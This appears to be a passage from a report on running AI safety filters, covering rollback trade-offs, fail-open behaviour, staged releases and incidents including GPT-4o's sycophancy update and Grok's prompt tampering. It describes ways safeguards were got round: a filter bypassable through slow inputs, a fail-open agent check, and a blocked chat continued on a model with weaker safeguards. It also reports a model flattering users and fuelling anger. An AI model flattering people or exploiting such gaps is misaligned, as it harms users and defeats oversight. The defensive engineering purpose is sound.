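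The table below gives a starting point for a hole that attackers know about. "Serious" could mean help with one kind of fraud, and "catastrophic" could mean help with a weapon that might kill thousands.

| Harm the hole allows | Regression: scattered extra blocks | Regression: one group loses the service | Regression: most users lose the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Keep the patch and correct it in the next release | Full rollback | Full rollback, automatic if possible |
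| Serious | Keep the patch and correct it soon | Partial rollback for that group | Rollback with a temporary broad block |
| Catastrophic | Keep the patch | Keep the patch and give the group a fallback model | Rollback behind a broad block that testers have tried to get past, or suspension |

If only a trusted reporter knows the attack, the operator can afford somewhat more risk. But it should assume that secrecy won't last.

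Suppose the imagined service has given everyone its retrained filter while 200 people a day are copying a posted jailbreak that allows serious harm. The filter catches 99% of harmful requests, but it also wrongly blocks 20,000 more harmless requests a day than the old filter did. All of these are among the 100,000 harmless requests that nurses and pharmacists send each day. Verified hospital and pharmacy accounts send 80% of those 100,000 requests. Engineers need two days to correct the filter.

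| Choice for the two days | Harmful requests that get through | Extra cost to harmless users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the patch until the correction is ready | 6 | 40,000 blocks |
| Full rollback | 420 | None |
| Old filter for verified hospitals and pharmacies only | 6 to 9 | 8,000 blocks |
| Old filter for everyone, with the jailbreak's topic sent to a fallback model | about 20 | 400,000 weaker answers |
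| Suspension | 0 | about 20 million lost requests |

The higher figure in the third row is based on the assumption that the verified customers send harmful requests as often as everybody else, which is unlikely. The fourth row is based on the assumptions that the topic makes up 2% of traffic and that the fallback model can't give dangerous help.

Compared with keeping the patch, a full rollback lets through about 100 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. A partial rollback lets through about 10,000, so it is the better choice here. But if the jailbreak gave real help with a nerve agent, even three more successes could be too many, and the hospitals should get a fallback model until the correction is ready.

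A rollback should also have an end date, because an operator that rolls back a safety patch and closes the incident leaves the original jailbreak unpatched. Microsoft expects its own rollbacks to last a few months at most, because by then its developers should have corrected the fix and released it again.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Even when the switch works, it may not reach every user at once. Vernon describes a Windows update in April 2020 that stopped some games from running because paid add-ons no longer appeared licensed. The first sign was about a dozen social media posts on April 27, when just over 110,000 devices had the update. At 7:40 p.m. on April 29, Microsoft decided to disable the fix that caused the problem, and it had started by 10:00. It had changed the setting on 145 million devices by 6:00 p.m. the next day and on 236 million by May 3. Most of these devices had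 never installed the faulty update, but the setting took effect only when a device restarted.

Long conversations and agent tasks can cause a similar delay if the service keeps them on the version they started with. If the service moves them immediately, the restored model reads a history that the faulty one wrote, and may continue in the same tone or follow the same bad plan. If a jailbreak succeeded earlier, the harmful answer is still in the conversation for the model to build on. A user may also have changed models deliberately. When a filter stopped a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let the user continue it on Sonnet 4, which had different safety measures. After a rollback, an operator should probably restart high-risk sessions and let ordinary chats continue, but run the restored filter over the whole history of those chats.

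Stored verdicts can bring the fault back unless each is tied to a fixed version of the filter, as Cisco's are. A service that saves verdicts without version labels could keep blocking a nurse's question after removing the filter that blocked it. Saved answers need version labels too.

An operator can't recall an email that an agent has sent or a recipe that an attacker has copied. It can only look for the damage, and that search depends on its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such search. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had to search the raw transcripts.

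Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every user message on the platforms, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attack testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, although Sonnet 5 could have missed some misuse. Any switch that disables a safeguard should leave its logging on and expire automatically.

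Other companies may also run copies of the model. Anthropic's 2025 fix for misrouted requests took two weeks to reach every platform. Microsoft runs its own filters on the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, so restoring a filter in ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily affect Azure's customers. The operator needs a list of these services and has to run the stored attack on each.

Customers adapt to a patch. A customer whose harmless requests were blocked for a week may have rewritten its prompts, moved the work to another model or added code to handle refusals. A rollback changes the system's behaviour for that customer a second time. Operators should announce the rollback to business customers, but if they identify the restored version too precisely, attackers also learn which jailbreak works again.

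### When the filter itself fails

A filter can stop working even when nobody has patched it, and the operator has to decide beforehand what the service does when that happens. A service that fails open lets traffic pass without the check, and one that fails closed blocks it. A service that fails stale uses the last version known to work. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare made failing stale its first choice. If the old configuration isn't available either, the company chooses between reduced protection and no service for each product. Its bot detection system now fails open, because customers would rather receive some unwanted traffic than have their websites go down.

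Azure's content filter fails open as well. If it is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message saying so. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, but the response still has a success code, so a developer who doesn't check won't notice. Attackers may also be able to bypass the filter if they find inputs that take it unusually long to process.

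Code can fail open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for AI agents. The check uses a model to determine whether a proposed action follows a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the action. Five of the check's six possible outcomes allow the action. Two later safeguards would block it if they received an error, but the check sends them an ordinary approval instead. Testers should therefore disconnect each filter on purpose and see what the complete service does.

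On the imagined service, about four harmful requests would get through in an hour without a filter on an ordinary day. Failing closed would stop them, along with about 417,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100,000 for each harmful one. No operator would accept that to prevent insults, so a filter against minor harm should fail open, with an alarm. If a single successful request could help kill many people, the filter should fail closed, but the operator may not have to block all traffic. If only the second stage failed in a system like that of Cunningham and colleagues, the service could block just the 5.5% of traffic that reaches that stage, or about 23,000 requests an hour.

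Failing stale, which means falling back to the stored version when a new one won't load, suits most filters, but it can undo a safety patch. If the older filter lacks the patch, the hole reopens, and every dashboard may still look normal. The stored version should therefore include the interim measure. If the hole is catastrophic and no patched version is available, the service should fail closed by blocking requests on the affected topic.

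### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update had made the model sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

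OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them into one new model. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

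The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

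The live comparison was a weak check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please people in the moment was likely to do well on both. In OpenAI's account of the review, only the testers' impressions pointed to a problem.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

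- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday, April 25: The rollout was complete, and the company began watching early use and feedback.
- Sunday, April 27: OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday, April 28: It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

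The prompt change was a good interim measure because it was quick and, according to OpenAI, reduced much of the harm, though OpenAI didn't publish measurements. Rolling back the update was an easier choice than rolling back a safety patch would be, because the previous model was more balanced and the update hadn't closed any known hole. Users presumably lost the update's memory improvements and fresher data, but OpenAI could release those again later.

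OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised changes to training and system prompts, wider testing by users before release and more control over the model's personality. The longer account, on May 2, added the failures in the review and announced changes to it:

- Problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the live comparison looks good.
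- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one because it expected few people to notice the difference.

The first change matters most, because it addresses the decision that let the update through. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, who weighs their objections against good test results, or what would make the company release an update anyway.

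## When urgent changes skip the staged rollout

During an attack, an operator may want to release a protective change to everyone at once. In the outages below, most of the damage came from a setting, a data file or a few lines of instructions that nobody expected to break anything, and little came from the urgent fix.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare runs a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests to its customers' websites and blocks attacks. In early December 2025 the company was protecting customers against a critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory while inspecting it. Many React applications accept 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare decided to raise its own limit to match. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of what followed on the same day:

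1. Engineers began releasing the higher limit through the company's gradual deployment system.
2. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules didn't support it.
3. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule.
4. The kill switch worked through a global configuration system that had no stages. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48.
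5. On the older of Cloudflare's two proxy programs, the software skipped the test rules as intended, then tried to read the results they would have produced. There were none, so the program failed and visitors got an error message instead of a website.
6. Automated alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered by 09:12.

The outage affected about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves, for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was rolling out the urgent change, the higher limit, in stages. It switched off the tool without a staged rollout, even though the tool could have stayed broken for a day without hurting a customer.

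Cloudflare's engineers had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents, and this time they again followed the written procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules, and the code for that case had contained a bug for years. If they had applied the switch to 1% of servers first, only about 0.28% of traffic would have failed.

The repair was also slower than it had to be. The reversal took about a minute to spread, so staff spent the other 20 minutes or so finding the cause and getting to the controls. *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published two weeks later, admits that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed.

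### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

A longer Cloudflare outage 17 days earlier had involved a machine learning classifier. The classifier scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide whom to block. It bases each score on traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every server, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

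That day engineers were changing permissions on the database that produces the file. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change gave the query that produces the file access to a second copy of the same tables, so the file listed features more than once. The classifier normally uses about 60 features. The new file exceeded the proxy software's fixed limit of 200, and the software crashed.

The database change was gradual, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, but the team wasn't confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. At 14:30 an older file was back in place and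 most traffic was flowing. A staged release protects users only if everything the change produces is staged too, and here each bad file went to the whole network at once.

The newer of the two proxy programs returned errors, which everybody noticed. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. An AI operator should worry more about the second kind of failure, because a safety filter that gives every request the same score can look healthy on a chart of crashes and delays.

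Cloudflare listed enabling more global kill switches as one of its remedies that day. That was reasonable, but the December 5 outage began with an existing kill switch. The company had also promised to stage its configuration changes but hadn't finished that work by December 5.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs so deep in Windows that a fault can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, an update to this software crashed computers around the world. It affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

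CrowdStrike updated its product in two ways. New versions of the program, called the sensor, went through extensive testing, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, the patterns that tell the sensor what to look for, went out separately so that the company could respond quickly to new threats, and it was not rolled out in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that this content is configuration data, not code.

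The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody noticed the mismatch for almost five months. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value. The first four patterns released to customers also worked without trouble.

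On July 19, one of two new patterns was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked content before release also expected 21 values, so it passed the pattern. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which helped only computers that hadn't yet received it. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online. An AI company that ships filters to customers' computers or phones would face the same slow recovery.

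CrowdStrike released the update as part of regular operations, not in response to an emergency, to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It had built the fast route for urgent threats but used it for every update of that type. It had also relied on one successful stress test in March instead of testing each later pattern. Microsoft's certification of the sensor had a similar gap, since the tests used only the content that existed at the time.

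### Grok, May and July 2025

A system prompt is even easier to change than a detection pattern. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, quoted by VentureBeat, said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

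xAI reversed the change and promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't alter a prompt without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. It didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review. It had already blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out, so the review process had apparently failed at least twice.

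Grok failed again less than two months later, when it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code that runs before the model receives a post brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When users posted extremist views, Grok matched their tone. Staff noticed the problem the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

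To find the cause, xAI ran experiments with parts of the instructions removed. Anthropic later used the same method on Claude Code's prompt, and it suits any failure caused by a long prompt. On the same morning, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had changed the system prompt to tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI blamed only the old instructions, and without its test results outsiders can't tell whether this newer, deliberate change contributed.

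Both incidents matter for patching, even though neither began with a safety patch, because an operator that wants to block a jailbreak within minutes uses the same controls. The May incident might have had nothing to do with improving the product. If xAI's explanation for July is right, its remedies of publishing the approved prompt and reviewing changes to it would probably not have stopped the fault, because separate code added the harmful lines afterwards. By July 15 xAI had changed the prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new model had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own views.

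### What went wrong each time

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had both built careful release systems for code but left other changes outside them. This had some logic, because a new program can do anything, whereas a setting only selects among behaviours that engineers have already written and, in theory, tested. But the engineers had tested only the values in use at the time. CrowdStrike's program, which hadn't changed, could safely handle a wildcard in field 21 but not a specific value, although both were valid. The distinction between code and settings is even weaker for a language model, because a new sentence in the prompt can change the answer to any question.

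Several of the failures required a combination of two changes. On December 5, the higher firewall limit led engineers to switch off the test tool. At xAI, a code update interacted with instructions that had been retired but not deleted. In Claude Code, unrelated experiments hid the bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning. An operator rushing out a patch should therefore freeze other changes to the same service, including small ones that seem only to prepare for the patch.

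Engineers may be especially tempted to switch off a tool that fails when they apply an urgent fix. Cloudflare's decision to do so was defensible because the tool didn't protect anything in live service. But a test that breaks during an emergency is also a sign that the change doesn't fit some part of the system. Suppose an AI company releases a filter that returns a new kind of verdict, and the monitoring program can't read it. If someone silences the monitor to stop the false alarms, nobody will see the real ones. It would be safer to keep the alarms on and have a person review them, or to hold the release until the monitor can handle the new format.

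### Checks that an emergency shouldn't waive

Most of these failures would have shown up in a very short test. The times below are rough estimates.

| Incident | A check that would probably have caught it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Load the new content on one Windows computer with the current sensor | Minutes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Make the system refuse a new prompt until a second employee approves it | Minutes, if someone is on call |
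| Grok, July 2025 | Compare the full text the model receives with the approved prompt | Seconds |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Compare the number of features in the file with the software's limit | Under a second |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Use the kill switch on one server with the older proxy and send it requests | Minutes |

For an urgent change to a filter or prompt, a sensible minimum would be the following:

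- The complete service, set up as in production, loads the change and answers a test request.
- A few hundred stored harmless requests still get through, and a few stored attacks still fail.
- The change runs in shadow mode for ten minutes if it affects a filter, then on about 1% of traffic for a few minutes.
- A second person has read it.
- Someone has confirmed how to reverse it and is watching the results.

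On the imagined service, ten minutes would clearly expose a filter that had tripled the rate of false positives. The few minutes at 1% are for finding crashes and faults in how the parts fit together, which shadow mode may not show. Cisco's fast track for text rules likewise requires even an urgent rule to pass an automatic scan of stored prompts.

Two-person approval works only if the software enforces it. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. Approval can stop one person from acting alone, but it is a weaker defence against bugs and honest mistakes. In Cloudflare's case, a colleague asked to approve switching off an unused test tool would most likely have said yes.

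Emergency access, often called "break glass" access, lets certain staff temporarily take extra powers. At Cloudflare, only a handful of people had it before the outages, and it covered only some of the tools. In November, customers who weren't already logged in to the dashboard couldn't change their settings, because the login page depended on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that was also down. The company has since widened emergency access and rehearsed using it. Wider access also means more people could push through a change alone, so it makes sense to require two people to open it and to record everything they do with it.

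Rehearsals should cover each kind of component that a kill switch might disable. Cloudflare's kill switch had a good record, but only on other types of rule. An AI operator that has practised disabling a text rule shouldn't assume that the same switch works on a trained classifier whose score feeds into a later calculation. If the classifier is disabled, that calculation may treat the missing score as zero, which on many scales means harmless.

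When a temporary change turns a safeguard off, the safeguard should come back on automatically at the end date. The flag that left Anthropic's biological weapons filters off for contractors stayed in place for almost a year, until April 2026. If it had expired after 30 days, somebody would have had to renew it, and would probably have asked why the filters were off. When the temporary change is a block, the end date should trigger an alert to the owner and then the owner's manager. The block should stay until one of them decides, because removing it automatically could reopen the hole overnight. Retired instructions should also be deleted from the code. xAI's old lines could return because they were still there.

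After an emergency release, the operator should also run the full regression suite, including the tests it skipped, within a day or so while the change is live, and treat a failure as it would have before the release. Applying the wider lessons takes longer. After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. It later wrote rules based on what it had learned. An AI reviewer checks all new code against these rules and sends possible violations to a person. According to Cloudflare, two of the rules would have barred the coding patterns behind both outages. Such rules can only prevent mistakes similar to earlier ones, and only if the reviewer notices the violation.

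### Staged release for settings

Cloudflare's main remedy was to treat configuration like code. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1 that the work was complete. The work centred on Snapstone, a tool that packages settings for gradual release. Each team defines what goes into a package, such as a data file like the one in November or a control flag like the one in December. The team must also decide beforehand which measurements count as success, how quickly the release should advance and what happens if it fails. Teams could stage settings before Snapstone, but many didn't because they had to build most of the machinery themselves.

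The company also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first. Even with this staging, one such service, which runs customers' own programs, started more than 50 releases in a week. Updating free customers first protects paying customers, but free customers are a poor sample of customers as a whole. The December fault affected only customers who combined the older proxy with a particular set of rules. If few free customers had that combination, a first stage limited to them could have shown no problem. Similarly, an AI operator that tries a filter on free chat users first would learn little about how it affects hospitals or coding agents.

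Cloudflare believes the finished work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because both faults broke traffic immediately and completely, and a small first stage detects such faults best. But Cloudflare claims only that "in most cases" its internal settings no longer reach the network instantly.

Cloudflare's repair programme caused an outage of its own on February 20, 2026. The company was automating a risky manual task, the removal of customers' internet addresses from its network on request. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to a query that should have returned only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion. The query left a value blank, so the server returned every block, and the new automated task began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time it had removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks.

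Three quarters of the blocks survived because the task worked through its list gradually. But nothing stopped it automatically, and stopping it didn't restore the deleted records. Some customers could restore their own addresses from the dashboard. For others, the task had also removed the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's products, and engineers didn't finish rebuilding those until 23:03, more than four hours after the deletions had stopped. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts any process making changes too fast or too broadly. An AI operator could use one, for instance, to stop a system from automatically suspending more than a set number of accounts in an hour.

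Data that goes stale quickly is also hard to release in stages. The bot classifier gets a new file every five minutes, so a release that took an hour would always be about 12 files behind. For data like this, the operator has to rely mainly on instant checks of size, format and range, and keep the last good file when a new one fails.

### Changes authorized in advance

An operator can also do much of the checking before the emergency. US rules for medical devices offer a worked-out model. Normally, the maker of a device needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That suits AI software badly, since its makers want to retrain it as new data arrives. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency issued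 final guidance on such plans for AI software. It calls them predetermined change control plans, and they have three parts:

- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **A modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and which results it must reach.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

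The maker can then release a listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a hypothetical program that warns hospital staff of sepsis might have a plan that allows retraining on data from new hospitals if recall stays at 90% or more and false alarms don't increase. The maker could release a retrained version with 93% recall and fewer false alarms, but the plan wouldn't cover a version with 89% recall or one that also detects strokes.

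An AI operator could write a similar list for the people on call. The limits here are invented.

| Change authorized in advance | Limits | What still has to happen on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a filter's threshold | No lower than a value the team has tested on ordinary traffic, for at most 72 hours | Ten minutes in shadow mode |
| Add a text-matching rule | Blocks at most one in 100,000 stored harmless prompts | The automatic scan, then a few minutes at 1% |
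| Send a topic to the fallback model | Only topics from a tested list, and only up to the fallback's capacity | A test request on each platform |
| Disable a tool | Only tools that the team has disabled in a drill | A check on jobs already running |

Any change outside the list needs the fuller process or a senior decision. The list shortens an emergency considerably because nobody has to debate at night whether a threshold of 0.60 is acceptable.

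The analogy with the FDA has limits. The FDA's plans are meant for improvements that a maker can foresee, and a regulator reviews them, whereas an AI company would usually approve its own list. New jailbreaks are often of a kind nobody foresaw. Advance approval can also create false confidence. CrowdStrike in effect approved a whole type of pattern after one stress test, then released individual patterns without testing each on a real sensor. Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for their kill switch in a case where it had not been tested. The FDA's approach is stricter, since the maker has to run the agreed tests on every version. An AI operator's list should likewise authorize a change only within the range the operator has tested, and still require a short test on the day of the change.

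### The price of each check

All these checks leave people exposed to the attack for longer. Cloudflare's engineers had good reason to hurry, since attackers wanted to exploit the React vulnerability. The company still calls its ability to update the whole network within seconds a feature, although it concedes that such speed is rarely necessary. Customers also depend on fast updates. On November 25, 2026, Cloudflare recorded an incident because some changes customers made to their firewall rules were slow to take effect (APIStatus.watch, *Cloudflare incident on Nov 25, 2026*, 2026). The cause isn't public, so the incident isn't evidence against Snapstone, but any such delay hurts a customer who is trying to block an attacker.

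On the imagined service, a text rule could stop 120 copies of a posted jailbreak a day, or five an hour. Delaying the rule by 20 minutes for checks would therefore let through between one and two harmful requests. A faulty rule that blocked everything for 25 minutes, as long as Cloudflare's December outage, would turn away about 174,000 harmless requests. If one emergency rule in 100 had such a fault and the checks always caught it, the checks would keep the service from turning away about 1,700 harmless requests per release on average, or roughly 1,000 for each harmful request let through.

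A full day of checks looks much worse than twenty minutes, because it would let through 120 harmful requests, about 70 times as many, and would mostly add protection against smaller faults that the operator can correct after the release. So the objection is a good reason to avoid a long queue of approvals, but only a weak reason to skip a few quick checks. Where possible, an operator should run the checks at the same time, with one engineer testing the rule while a colleague reads it.

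If the ordinary route takes a week, teams will start calling routine changes urgent, and the emergency route will become the normal one, as CrowdStrike's fast route did for detection content. Counting emergency releases each month would show this early. If the count rises, speeding up the ordinary route is usually better than tightening the emergency one, which would leave engineers with no fast way to respond to a real attack.

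When a single harmful answer could contribute to many deaths, even a twenty-minute delay may be too long, but the operator doesn't have to release an untested patch. It can use a switch it tested weeks before to send all traffic on the topic to a fallback model, and check the narrower rule while the switch is on. In the imagined service, if the topic makes up 2% of traffic, about 2,800 people would get a weaker answer during those twenty minutes.
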